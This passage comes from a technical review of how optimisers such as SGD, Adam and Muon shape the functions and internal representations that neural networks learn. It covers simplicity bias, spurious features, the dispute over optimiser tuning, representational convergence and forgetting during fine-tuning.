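For the group with the highest predicted volatility, the MLP trained with SGD had a daily turnover of 16.5% on held-out data, compared with 10.7% for the MLP trained with Muon. Their Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk before trading costs, were almost identical, at 0.849 and 0.850. If replacing $100 of shares cost 10 cents, the SGD portfolio would spend about 4.2% of its value on trading each year and the Muon portfolio about 2.7%.

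No optimiser produced the lowest turnover in every case. In the same group, SGD had the lowest turnover for the CNN and the LSTM, and the three optimisers hardly differed for the transformer. These comparisons used only one network for each combination of architecture and optimiser, so they have no seed baseline, and some of the difference in turnover could come from chance.

Such effects are also unusually easy to find when predicting volatility, because the target is so noisy that many functions fit it about equally well. The networks were small too, with about 280,000 weights in the MLP.

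A linear model that used only the average volatility over the past week, month and quarter had an error of 0.5671, lower than the best network's 0.5747. Someone who wanted accurate forecasts would have chosen the linear model, whose fit does not depend on an optimiser's path. The study is good evidence that networks with similar errors can make different predictions, but it does not show how large the effect is on cleaner data or in large language models.

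### Simplicity bias and the order of learning

The volatility study does not establish why the optimisers learned different functions. *To Use or not to Use Muon*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, offers one possible explanation. Gradient descent often learns a simple function first and adds complexity in stages, a tendency called simplicity bias. According to the paper, Muon loses this bias because it learns strong and weak patterns at the same rate.

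The theory starts with a two-layer linear network learning a target matrix. Each singular value $s$ of the target is the strength of one pattern the network has to learn. Let $\sigma$ be the strength the network has learned so far, starting close to zero. With very small steps and suitable starting weights, gradient descent follows

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = 2\sigma(s-\sigma)$$

while idealised Muon, which has no momentum and equalises singular values exactly, follows

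$$\sigma(t) = \min(t^2, s)$$

Under gradient descent, a pattern grows slowly at first because its growth is proportional to $\sigma$. Strong patterns also grow faster than weak ones. Under idealised Muon, every pattern grows at the same rate until the network has learned it. The table gives the learned strengths for a target with one pattern of strength 4 and one of strength 1, when gradient descent starts with both at 0.001.

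| Time | Gradient descent, strong | Gradient descent, weak | Muon, strong | Muon, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.99 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

The order in which the two rules learn patterns can be compared, though their time scales cannot. Gradient descent learns the strong pattern completely before it learns much of the weak one. In between, it slows down near a saddle point, where the slope is almost zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. Muon avoids such delays, which helps explain its speed.

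Both rules learn the same function in this example. The order of learning can affect the final function when several functions fit the data, because gradient descent may find a simple solution first and have nothing more to learn.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* proves a similar result for a simplified form of attention, the mechanism that transformers use to combine information from different positions in a text. A transformer has several attention heads, each of which can pick out different information. Gradient descent trained the heads one at a time, while idealised Muon trained them all together. The proof assumes specially aligned starting weights, but simulations without it gave the same pattern.

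### Tasks with a shared structure

Learning patterns one at a time should help when a single simple rule explains many cases. The paper tested this on a network with seven input sources and seven outputs. Each source encoded the numbers 1 to 4 differently, but a given number had the same target for every combination of source and output. All the information passed through one shared layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 source-output combinations.

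SGD and idealised Muon both fitted the training data perfectly. The SGD network was also correct on the 35 combinations left out of training, but the Muon network generalised poorly to them. Earlier theory suggests that a route through the network that serves many combinations receives a larger gradient than a route that serves only one, so gradient descent learns the shared route first. Muon would remove this advantage because it equalises the sizes of the updates.

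The paper's transformer experiment used the numbers 1 to 8 arranged in a circle. In each sequence, the network had to continue counting with a fixed skip. With a skip of 3, for example, the sequence runs 1, 4, 7, 2, 5. The network trained on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and was then tested on a skip of −2. A small two-layer transformer trained with SGD handled the skip of −2 nearly as well as a skip of 2, but the same transformer trained with Muon did poorly. Adam and AdamW failed too, so the weakness is not unique to Muon.

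The advantage of SGD depended heavily on the set-up. The main experiment used squared error and a transformer that consisted only of attention layers. SGD no longer learned the unseen skip when the researchers made any one of these changes:

- They replaced squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models.
- They added layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network.
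- They added the fully connected layers that transformers normally have between attention layers.

Ordinary language models have all three features, or close variants of them, so the experiment is weak evidence that Muon harms these models. But it shows that models trained with two different optimisers can fit the same sequences and still make different predictions on a related one.

The researchers also tried to help the other optimisers. Neither stronger weight decay nor introducing the skips gradually helped Muon. AdamW learned the unseen skip better when they let the weights start learning one group at a time, although its success varied greatly with the step size. This supports the idea that the order in which weights learn affects generalisation.

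### Spurious features

A simplicity bias can also be harmful. A spurious feature, such as the background in photographs of birds, predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. If the spurious feature is simpler than the real one, an optimiser biased towards simple functions may produce a network that relies on it.

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared gradient descent with Adam on a problem with two useful inputs. The first input, $x_1$, roughly separated the two classes. The second, $x_2$, was near zero for the negative class and well above or below zero for the positive class. They proved that gradient descent uses only $x_1$ and predicts its sign, whereas sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, uses both inputs and predicts approximately the sign of

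$$3x_1 + |x_2|$$

For the input (−0.1, 0.6), a network trained with gradient descent predicts the negative class, while one trained with sign descent predicts the positive class. Vasudeva and colleagues also proved that the rule learned by sign descent has a lower test error under certain conditions. The proofs assume unlimited data, a simplified loss and a fixed output layer.

Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam did better than SGD on six datasets with spurious features. Several of these tests measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of examples where the network does worst. In a dataset of bird photographs, that group might be waterbirds shown on land. Vasudeva and colleagues add that a simplicity bias can help on familiar inputs, and they do not claim that either optimiser is always better.

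*To Use or not to Use Muon* presents a case where SGD did better than Muon. The researchers added one bright pixel to each MNIST training image, at a position that depended on the digit. A network could classify these images by the digit, the pixel or both. When the pixel in a test image was at the position for a different digit, the SGD network more often predicted the digit shown, and the Muon network more often predicted the digit that matched the pixel.

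The result reversed when the pixel was bright enough. SGD's bias towards strong features helped when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the stronger feature. When the pixel was very bright, the same bias favoured the pixel, and Muon did better on images without one. This can reconcile the experiment with Vasudeva and colleagues' results, since which optimiser is less affected by a spurious feature depends on how strong that feature is compared with the real one.

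For images without a pixel, the experiment compared the highest accuracy that each network reached during training. Someone who did not know about the spurious feature would have no such images and could not tell when to stop training for the best result. The difference also almost disappeared when 5% or 10% of the training images had no added pixel, with SGD, Adam and Muon all reaching nearly perfect accuracy on digits alone. They still differed when the pixel and the digit conflicted.

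### The dispute over tuning

The main objection to such comparisons is that they may reflect how well the researchers tuned each optimiser. The dispute goes back at least to 2017, when Wilson and colleagues found that SGD generalised better than Adam and other adaptive methods. They also constructed a classification problem on which SGD makes no test errors while Adam is wrong almost half the time.

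For example, suppose 60 training examples have the label 1 and 40 have the label −1. The first feature equals the label, and the next two always equal 1. Each example also has its own features, which are 1 for that example and 0 for every other. An example has one such feature if its label is 1 and five if its label is −1. A linear model, with weights starting at zero, learns to predict the labels by minimising squared error.

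| Rule | Output for a new example with label 1 | Output for a new example with label −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.99 | −0.94 |
| Sign descent | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Both rules fit the training data exactly, but sign descent classifies every new example as 1. It gives the informative first feature the same weight as each of the two constant features, so their combined effect is larger than that of the first feature. If the new examples have the same mix of labels as the training data, sign descent gets 40% of them wrong, and the error rate approaches 50% as the classes become more equal in size.

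This kind of example shows that adaptive methods can generalise worse, but not that they usually do. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi et al., 2019) showed that changing how researchers tune the optimisers can easily change their ranking. As tuning increased, the rankings settled into a predictable order in which a more general optimiser never did worse than its special cases.

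SGD is a special case of momentum in which the momentum coefficient is zero. Momentum is nearly a special case of Adam, because a large enough $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator of Adam's update and leaves a momentum step with step size $\eta/\epsilon$. With enough tuning, Adam should therefore do at least as well as momentum. Claims that Adam generalises worse, or learns a different function, can only apply to the range of settings people normally use.

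Researchers also disagree about how much tuning is realistic. *How much progress have we made in neural network training?* (2020) argues that some reported improvements may come from poor tuning of the older methods. It also argues that comparisons based on a random search of settings can exaggerate the importance of tuning and make optimisers look worse than they are in practice.

New optimisers have shown smaller advantages in more carefully tuned benchmarks than was first claimed. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) tested ten optimisers on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. Earlier papers had claimed that alternatives to AdamW were 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Compared with well-tuned AdamW, matrix-based optimisers such as Muon and Shampoo were 1.4 times as fast for the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast for the largest.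 The paper also found that the best settings for one optimiser could be poor for another, and that optimisers should be compared at the end of training.

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared 11 methods, also with extensive tuning. Some beat AdamW, but only for certain training lengths, while others were consistently worse. Neither result shows whether the finished models learned the same function.

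Tuning can also change which function a network learns, even when the update rule stays the same. Cortesi and colleagues took an MLP trained with SGD and continued training it for 20 epochs, once with the same step size and once with a tenth of it. The predictions of the two resulting networks were 0.0555 apart, slightly more than the average distance of 0.0539 between MLPs trained with Adam and with Muon.

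## Whether internal representations converge

Two networks that make the same predictions can have different representations, as networks B and C did in the opening section's table. Researchers have found that separately trained networks often have similar representations, but their experiments have mostly varied the architecture and data, not the optimiser.

### How to compare two representations

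To compare two hidden layers, researchers feed both networks the same $n$ inputs and record each layer's activity. Comparing the layers unit by unit makes no sense because the fifth unit of one has no particular relation to the fifth unit of the other, and the layers may have different widths. Three common measures avoid this problem.

Linear regression predicts the activity of each unit in one layer from a weighted sum of the activities of the units in the other. The score, $R^2$, is the share of the variation that the prediction captures. Rotating or stretching the predicting layer's activity doesn't change the score, as long as no information is lost.

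Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether the same pairs of inputs produce similar activity in both layers. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two layers' activities, with one row per input and each unit's average subtracted. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

Rotating one layer's activity or multiplying all of it by the same number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching it in one direction does not.

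The third measure finds the $k$ inputs whose activity is closest to that of input $i$, and does this separately in each network. If these sets of neighbours are $N_k^X(i)$ and $N_k^Y(i)$, the score is the average share of neighbours that the networks have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)\rvert}{k}$$

It depends on which inputs are close together but not on the distances between them.

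These measures can disagree even in tiny networks. Network B from the opening section has hidden activity $(x_1, x_2)$, and network C has $(x_1+x_2, 0)$. A new network, E, has hidden activity $(x_1, 10x_2)$ and outgoing weights of 1 and 0.1. All three output $x_1+x_2$. The table compares them on the four inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

| Measure | B and C | B and E |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ when predicting the other network from B | 1 | 1 |
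| $R^2$ when predicting B from the other network | 0.5 | 1 |
| CKA | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Shared neighbours, $k=2$ | 0.75 | 1 |

C cannot distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1), while E keeps all the information and only stretches one direction. CKA gives both pairs the same score. On the original training inputs, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, every measure gives both pairs a perfect score, so the choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of measure. None of the measures uses a layer's outgoing weights, so they would also give C and D a perfect score, although those networks respond very differently to another training step.

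### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if the models have different architectures or learn from different kinds of data. In some of their tests, they gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, and found that the more capable language models had representations more like those of the vision models.

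Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can appear more similar just because they are larger. One reason is that CKA can rise with layer width even when the layers are unrelated. For two layers of independent Gaussian random numbers and 1,024 inputs, CKA is about 0.5 with 1,024 units in each layer and about 0.89 with 8,192. The chance score for shared neighbours does not depend on width. It is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours and $n$ inputs, or about 1% with ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

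The other reason is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 30 layers each give 900 pairs, and the highest of 900 chance scores is well above the average.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then recomputed the highest score. Repeating this many times gave a threshold $\tau$ that chance rarely exceeds. The calibrated score is

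$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

where $s$ is the original score. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the test of Huh and colleagues with 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the capability of the language model. After calibration, the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in CKA with model size. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models' representations are becoming more alike in which inputs are neighbours, but not in the distances between inputs or in overall geometry. They called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They found the same pattern between language and video models, though only the larger video models showed the trend.

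*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison had mixed two questions, whether a measure is local or global and whether it depends on distances. Shared neighbours is a local measure that disregards distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on them. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that disregards distances. For each model, it joined all $n$ inputs with $n-1$ links of the shortest total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counted the links that two models had in common. This overlap remained after calibration and generally grew with model capacity, so the agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

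They then gave less weight to a shared neighbour or link if the two models disagreed about its length. As they made this penalty stricter, the scores fell and the trend with capacity flattened, both locally and globally. At the middle setting, a 1% difference in length removes 63% of a link's weight, and at the strictest it removes almost all of it. Low scores at these settings would be unsurprising even for quite similar models, but the gradual flattening supports the view that relations converge more than distances do.

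Both groups in the 2026 dispute find agreement between representations well above chance, so their dispute is about what converges. Simon and colleagues also include common representations among the universal phenomena that a theory of deep learning should explain.

### Less evidence about optimisers

These studies compare models that differ in size, architecture and type of training data. They do not deliberately vary the optimiser, and most large language and vision models of the period used Adam or AdamW. The models' representations may therefore be similar partly because the models share an optimiser.

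Konda's 50 transformers, trained from different random seeds, attended to the same positions in their input, but all of them used AdamW, so the result does not show whether the optimiser matters. Mao and colleagues compared optimisers, but they measured predictions, which can agree when representations do not. To show that representations converge across optimisers, researchers would have to find that they are as similar between networks trained with different optimisers as between networks that differ only in seed.

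### How SGD can align two networks

In one simple model, SGD alone produces the agreement. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) proved that two deep linear networks end with the same representation, up to rotation and scale, if they minimise a loss that approximates the effects of SGD. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) explains the argument and the ways it can fail.

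Each network computes

$$f(x) = M^O W_D\cdots W_2W_1M^I x$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W_1,\dots,W_D$, while $M^O$ and $M^I$ are fixed invertible matrices that stand for the rest of a larger network. The two networks can have different depths, widths and fixed matrices. They can also receive the inputs in different forms, such as a length in metres for one and in centimetres for the other. The targets are a linear function of the inputs plus random noise.

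Most solutions to this problem are not aligned. Multiplying $W_1$ by an invertible matrix $T$ and $W_2$ by $T^{-1}$ leaves the network's function and loss unchanged, but changes its hidden activity from $h$ to $Th$. Unless $T$ only rotates and rescales, the similarities between the hidden activity for different inputs change too.

SGD chooses among these solutions through the penalty on squared gradients that its finite steps and random batches introduce. Up to a constant factor on the second term, it approximately minimises

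$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta)] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla\ell(\theta)\rVert^2$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a single example and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the examples. The theorem takes the limit of a very small step size $\eta$, in which the penalty only decides between solutions with the same lowest loss. For full-batch gradient descent, Barrett and Dherin's penalty vanishes at an exact fit. Here it does not, because noise in the targets prevents the network from fitting every example, and each example still has a gradient of its own even when the average gradient is zero.

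Suppose a two-layer network has to copy two independent inputs, each with a variance of one, to two outputs, and the two targets are equally noisy. Its hidden activity could be $(x_1, x_2)$, as in B, or $(x_1, 10x_2)$, as in E. The gradient on a weight is the activity entering it multiplied by the error signal sent back to it. In E, the second unit's large activity greatly increases the gradients on its outgoing weights. Its small outgoing weight reduces the gradients on its incoming weights, but by much less in total. The penalty is 25.5 times as large for E's representation as for B's, so SGD is biased towards B's.

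The general proof has three steps:

1. For any stretching of a hidden layer, the penalty has a single minimum, where the gradients on its incoming and outgoing weights balance.
2. The noise in the targets is independent of the inputs, so this balance becomes a relation between the layer's activity and the error signals that return to it. The two must vary in the same directions and in the same proportions.
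3. Every solution with the lowest loss has the same product of weight matrices. Together with the balance, this determines the hidden activity except for its scale and rotation. The fixed matrices, the form of the input and the layer's position all drop out.

For any hidden layers of networks A and B, this gives

$$h_A(x) = c\,R\,h_B(x)$$

where $c$ is a number and $R$ is a rotation (or reflection). The result also applies to two layers of the same network.

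This agreement comes from how SGD selects among equally good solutions. The loss cannot be the cause, because it is the same for every solution. The architecture alone does not cause the agreement either, because it permits infinitely many unaligned solutions. Huh and colleagues had suggested that greater model capacity, a bias towards simple functions and training on many tasks cause convergence, but none of these plays a role here.

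### When the alignment breaks

The theorem requires layers wide enough to represent the target function, no weight decay, and noise in the targets that does not depend on the input. It also describes the minimum of the penalised loss without proving that SGD reaches it. Ziyin and Chuang list several ways to lose the alignment:

- **Weight decay** favours balanced weights rather than balanced gradients. Suppose two networks learn to copy $(x_1, x_2)$ to their outputs, but one receives $x_2$ in metres and the other in centimetres. With slight weight decay and infinitely small steps, the first has hidden activity $(x_1, x_2)$ and the second $(x_1, 10x_2)$, up to rotation.
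- **Infinitely small steps** remove the penalty. The result then depends on the starting weights.
- **Different targets** can change the representation, even if one set of targets is an invertible transformation of the other.
- **Stopping at a saddle point** leaves part of the target function unlearned.
- **Different information** in the two sets of inputs can lead to different representations.
- **The edge of stability** can put the aligned solution out of reach, because the solution may be too sharp for the step size.

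In experiments by Ziyin and colleagues, two six-layer networks trained on differently transformed MNIST images became perfectly aligned at every pair of layers, whether the networks were linear or used a tanh nonlinearity. Two vision transformers of different sizes were also clearly aligned, though not perfectly. This is consistent with the theory, but partial alignment could also have other causes. Ziyin and Chuang put the CKA between real models at around 0.2, where 1 is perfect alignment.

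Perfect alignment would also be strange in a useful deep network. In the linear model, the middle layers all have the same representation because they do little except rotate it, whereas the layers of a practical network need to compute different things.

The proof does not extend to Adam, which uses a separate step size for each weight. Rotating the weights does not change the penalty for plain SGD, but Ziyin and colleagues note that separate step sizes would break this symmetry. Ziyin and Chuang leave open to what extent other learning algorithms produce universal representations.

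### The same function with different representations

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) gives a formula for every exact solution of a two-layer linear network, without assuming any optimiser. It shows that the network's hidden activity can take almost any form that keeps the information needed for the task. In one example, the points that represent a set of plants and animals form the shape of an elephant, yet the network's outputs are correct.

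They also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, then altered its weights so that the hidden activity for 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still classified every training image as it had before. Good performance therefore does not guarantee that a representation reflects the structure of the task.

Braun and colleagues asked which further requirements would restrict this freedom in the linear network. Doing well on a second dataset does not. Nor does robustness to noise in the inputs, because its effect depends only on the function that the whole network computes. Robustness to noise in the weights does restrict the representation. For suitably scaled noise, the expected loss over $P$ training examples is

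$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2 + c\right)$$

where the columns of $X$ are the inputs and $c$ is the same for all solutions. The first term grows with the hidden activity and the second with the outgoing weights. Minimising their sum determines the similarity between every pair of inputs, and leaves only rotations and reflections of the hidden activity free.

In the copying example, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every weight raises the expected loss by about 0.04 for B's representation and 1.02 for E's, again a ratio of 25.5. In a two-layer linear network, SGD's gradient penalty has the same form as the increase in loss from weight noise when the noise in the targets is equal in all directions. ES minimises the average loss under weight noise directly, so with small noise it should favour B's representation too. SGD and ES could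 then reach the same representation, while the one reached by gradient descent with infinitely small steps would depend on the starting weights. This prediction follows from the formulas for linear networks, and no experiments on large models directly support it.

Braun and colleagues tested how weight noise affects ReLU networks trained on MNIST. They altered the networks without changing the functions they computed, by adding units with no outgoing weights or by duplicating or rescaling existing units. When noise was added to the weights, test error rose more quickly in the altered networks than in the originals. It rose less in networks with duplicated units than in the other altered networks, because the noise in the two copies partly averaged out.

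These results also make the similarity measures harder to interpret. In the linear networks, regression scores depended more on the type of solution than on whether two networks computed the same function. A layer that carries extra information can predict many other layers, as B predicts C, even if the networks use that information differently. A regression score, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence about whether two optimisers have found the same function.

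### Muon and Adam in equivariant networks

*How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (Stupariu and Manolache, 2026) compares the representations that Adam and Muon produce. An equivariant network has a symmetry built into its architecture. For example, rotating a molecule rotates the forces the network predicts for its atoms by the same amount.

Stupariu and Manolache trained three architectures on the ModelNet40 dataset to recognise objects from points on their surfaces. EGNN is designed to account for rotations and other movements in space, while PointNet and DGCNN account only for the fact that the order of the points doesn't matter. They tuned the step size and weight decay separately for each optimiser. The table gives the average accuracy over four seeds and the sharpness of a representative network.

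| Architecture | Accuracy, Adam | Accuracy, Muon | Sharpness, Adam | Sharpness, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGNN | 76.9% | 82.1% | 27 | 129 |
| PointNet | 84.5% | 87.2% | 33 | 714 |
| DGCNN | 87.1% | 89.1% | 12 | 136 |

Muon's solutions were more accurate although they were much sharper. Their representations also used more directions, which Stupariu and Manolache measured with the effective rank. If $p_i$ is the $i$th singular value of the activity divided by the sum of all the singular values, the effective rank is

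$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

When the inputs are independent and have equal variance, the hidden activity has an effective rank of 2 in B and about 1.36 in E. In the last layer of EGNN, the effective rank was roughly twice as high with Muon as with Adam. It was also higher with Muon in the other two architectures, though the size of the difference varied.

The comparison used networks with different accuracy, so the higher rank may accompany better performance rather than be a separate effect of Muon. Stupariu and Manolache analysed representative networks and did not measure how much rank varies between seeds. They do not claim that the higher rank caused the better accuracy. Muon had a lower average error than Adam on nine of 12 molecular properties in the QM9 dataset, often by less than the variation between runs. It did about as well as Adam on a dataset of peptides and worse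 on ZINC, another molecular dataset.

Muon and Adam respond differently to rotations, which may be relevant. Rotating the coordinates of a weight matrix also rotates its gradient and Muon's idealised step. Sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, lacks this property. A gradient of (1, 0) gives a step of (1, 0), but rotating that gradient by 45 degrees gives a step of (1, 1), which is 41% longer. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) cites a finding that, in a suitable basis, Muon's step has this symmetry in equivariant networks and AdamW's does not. However, *Equivariance Breaks the Learning Rate* (2026) describes the reason for the different results as mostly unclear and notes that, for models of the forces between atoms, the gains depend on the architecture and optimiser.

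### Evolved and trained networks that draw the same picture

The most striking difference between representations comes from networks that each draw a single picture. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that visitors to the Picbreeder website evolved with networks trained by SGD to produce the same pictures.

Each network takes the position of a pixel and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it for every pixel draws the picture. The activity of each hidden unit across all the pixels also forms a picture, which shows how the network builds up its output. To make the comparison easier, Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved networks into ordinary layered ones that do exactly the same calculations.

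In one example, both networks draw a skull. The evolved network's hidden units often show coherent parts or symmetries, while those of the SGD-trained network look disorganised. Kumar and colleagues call the disorganised kind of representation "fractured entangled". In a fractured representation, the network splits one idea into disconnected pieces, such as by drawing the two halves of a symmetrical face separately. In an entangled one, features that should be independent affect each other, so changing a person's hair colour might also change the trees behind them. The opposite is a "unified factored" representation, which stores each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

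Kumar and colleagues tested this with weight sweeps, gradually changing one weight while keeping the others fixed. Sweeping one weight in the evolved network smoothly opens the skull's mouth. In the SGD-trained network, sweeps mostly distort the picture in ways that have no clear meaning. The mouth is a selected example and does not show how common such weights are, but they report that sweeps generally produced far more meaningful variations in the evolved networks.

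The experiment does not show that evolutionary search finds better representations than SGD, because several other things differed:

- **Objective.** SGD had to reproduce a given picture, while Picbreeder had no fixed target. Its users could also favour pictures whose offspring varied in interesting ways, which rewards useful responses to mutations.
- **History.** The evolved network passed through a series of other pictures that people had chosen. SGD went straight towards the skull.
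- **Structure.** The evolved networks started small and gained units and connections, while SGD trained a fixed architecture. Evolution also chose each unit's mathematical function, such as a sine wave for repeating patterns or a bell curve for symmetry.

The choice of picture may also favour evolution. The skull picture came from an evolved network, so the SGD network was trained to copy an image that already suited the evolved one. One could isolate the effect of the search rule by evolving networks towards a fixed picture of the skull, or by using SGD to train a growing network on the same series of ancestral pictures.

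Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary algorithms to produce fractured entangled representations too, especially with a single fixed objective. They suggest that SGD might produce fewer of them if it were used to search for novelty. They present the pictures as an analogy for large language models, not as evidence that such models have the same fault.

### Representation and forgetting

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether the difference matters when training continues. They trained a network on part of its input range to produce a variation of its original output, then trained it back to the original. After repeating this many times, they measured the error on the rest of the range.

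One of their tasks was the absolute value function, $|x|$. Three networks could each compute it correctly between −1 and 1, and then have only their outgoing weights and final bias trained on positive inputs, with a new target of $1.2x$. In the first network, one outgoing weight controls the output for both negative and positive inputs.

| Network before training | New output at 1 | New output at −1 |
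|---|---|---|
| Unified: $k\,[\max(x,0)+\max(-x,0)]$, with $k=1$ | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Separate: $\max(x,0)+\max(-x,0)$, with two outgoing weights | 1.2 | 1 |
| Entangled: $2\max(x,0)-\max(x+1,0)+1$ | 1.2 | 0.93 |

The unified network keeps its symmetry. In the entangled network, the positive side becomes steeper and the negative side shallower because one hidden unit affects both sides. Training these weights back to the original target would reverse the change exactly, but damage can accumulate when the hidden units change as well.

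The separate network is fractured because it stores the slope twice, but it cannot forget the negative side because nothing connects the two copies. Lehman and Stanley's test is therefore more sensitive to entanglement than to fracture.

The experiments compared conventionally trained networks with hand-designed ones on the absolute value task, and with Picbreeder networks on pictures. The hand-designed and Picbreeder networks, which have unified factored representations, forgot substantially less when learning new patterns. This advantage depended on the new patterns suiting the existing representation. If a pattern broke the symmetry, or differed too much from the original in one step, a unified network could also lose its structure and forget. The picture experiment varied the weight that opens the skull's mouth, a change that the evolved network already made easy, so the comparison does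 not predict how such networks would handle arbitrary new data.

Lehman and Stanley also trained new networks by gradient descent, adding a loss term that rewarded copying unified factored representations. These networks forgot less as well. Gradient descent can therefore reach a representation that resists forgetting when the loss rewards it, without the evolved network's history or search rule.

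## How the pretraining optimiser affects fine-tuning and forgetting

Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, such as solved maths problems. Fine-tuning can make the model worse at predicting the original text, which is a form of forgetting. In 2022 Hong Liu and colleagues reported that language models with the same pretraining loss could perform differently on later tasks. A low pretraining loss alone therefore does not show that an optimiser has produced a good model to fine-tune.

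### Why models with equal loss can respond differently

Suppose a layer has the weight matrix $W$, and a piece of pretraining text produces the activity $x$ at its input. The layer's output is $Wx$. Fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta W$, so the output for the old text shifts by $\Delta W x$. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, approximate the layer's contribution to forgetting, up to a constant factor, as

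$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W x\rVert^2$$

where the average is over the pretraining text. The same $\Delta W$ can be harmless in one model and damaging in another. If it changes only the weights that receive input from the first unit, a model whose old texts never activate that unit forgets nothing.

Liu and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 small, a language model with about 124 million weights, once with AdamW and once with Muon. The average stable rank of the weight matrices was 65.75 with AdamW and 114.72 with Muon, a difference like the one Zhang and colleagues found along paths between such models. They also measured how evenly a layer's activity was spread over its $d$ units:

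$$\frac{\lVert x\rVert_1}{\sqrt d\,\lVert x\rVert_2}$$

With 100 units, this measure is 1 if all are equally active and 0.1 if only one is active. It was lower for AdamW, especially for the activity entering each layer, so the AdamW model relied more on a few strongly active units.

Models pretrained with Muon and AdamW also differ in how sensitive they are to changes in their weights. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, added random noise to the weight matrices of pretrained models, scaled to 2% of each matrix's norm. The Muon models had lower loss before the noise was added, but their loss rose more than that of the AdamW models at every amount of pretraining data tested. This difference grew with more data.

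### Small networks that learn tasks in sequence

Pascanu and colleagues argue that an optimiser should cause less forgetting if it accounts for how weights act together. Suppose a model outputs $w_1+w_2$, both weights are zero and the target is 1. An optimiser that corrects each weight as if the other were fixed raises both by 1, so the output overshoots to 2. One that accounts for their joint effect raises each by ½. In their view, repeated overshooting makes a representation take up more directions than it needs, which makes later tasks more likely to disturb it.

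Pascanu and colleagues compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, the only one of the three that accounts for how weights interact. They trained networks with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. They tuned each optimiser separately, used the same starting weights for all three, and repeated the experiment with ten seeds. They used each task's test error to decide when to stop training on it. After the third task, the Shampoo networks had the highest average accuracy over all three tasks, which they attribute to less forgetting.

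The hidden activity of the Shampoo network also had a lower effective rank. Pascanu and colleagues measured this by counting the significant eigenvalues of the activity's covariance matrix, rather than using Stupariu and Manolache's entropy formula. Each eigenvalue gives the variance along one direction, so if the eigenvalues are 5, 4 and 0.01, the effective rank is about 2.

In a second experiment, networks learned to recognise the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, with one pass through the data for each pair. The network trained with Adam ended with high accuracy only on the last pair. The network trained with Shampoo also forgot, but kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Adam still led to more forgetting when its step size was lowered. Hidden activity for different digits was also less similar in the Shampoo network, which may explain why learning one pair interfered less with the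 others.

These experiments do not show that low effective rank causes the improvement. They are also weak evidence about Muon, which is closely related to Shampoo but produced a higher effective rank than Adam in Stupariu and Manolache's networks.

### Four studies of AdamW and Muon

The Moonlight language model's developers reported in 2025 that fine-tuning worked less well with a different optimiser from the one used in pretraining. Most open models are pretrained with Adam or AdamW, so if switching optimisers does make fine-tuning work less well, it will affect anyone who fine-tunes these models with Muon.

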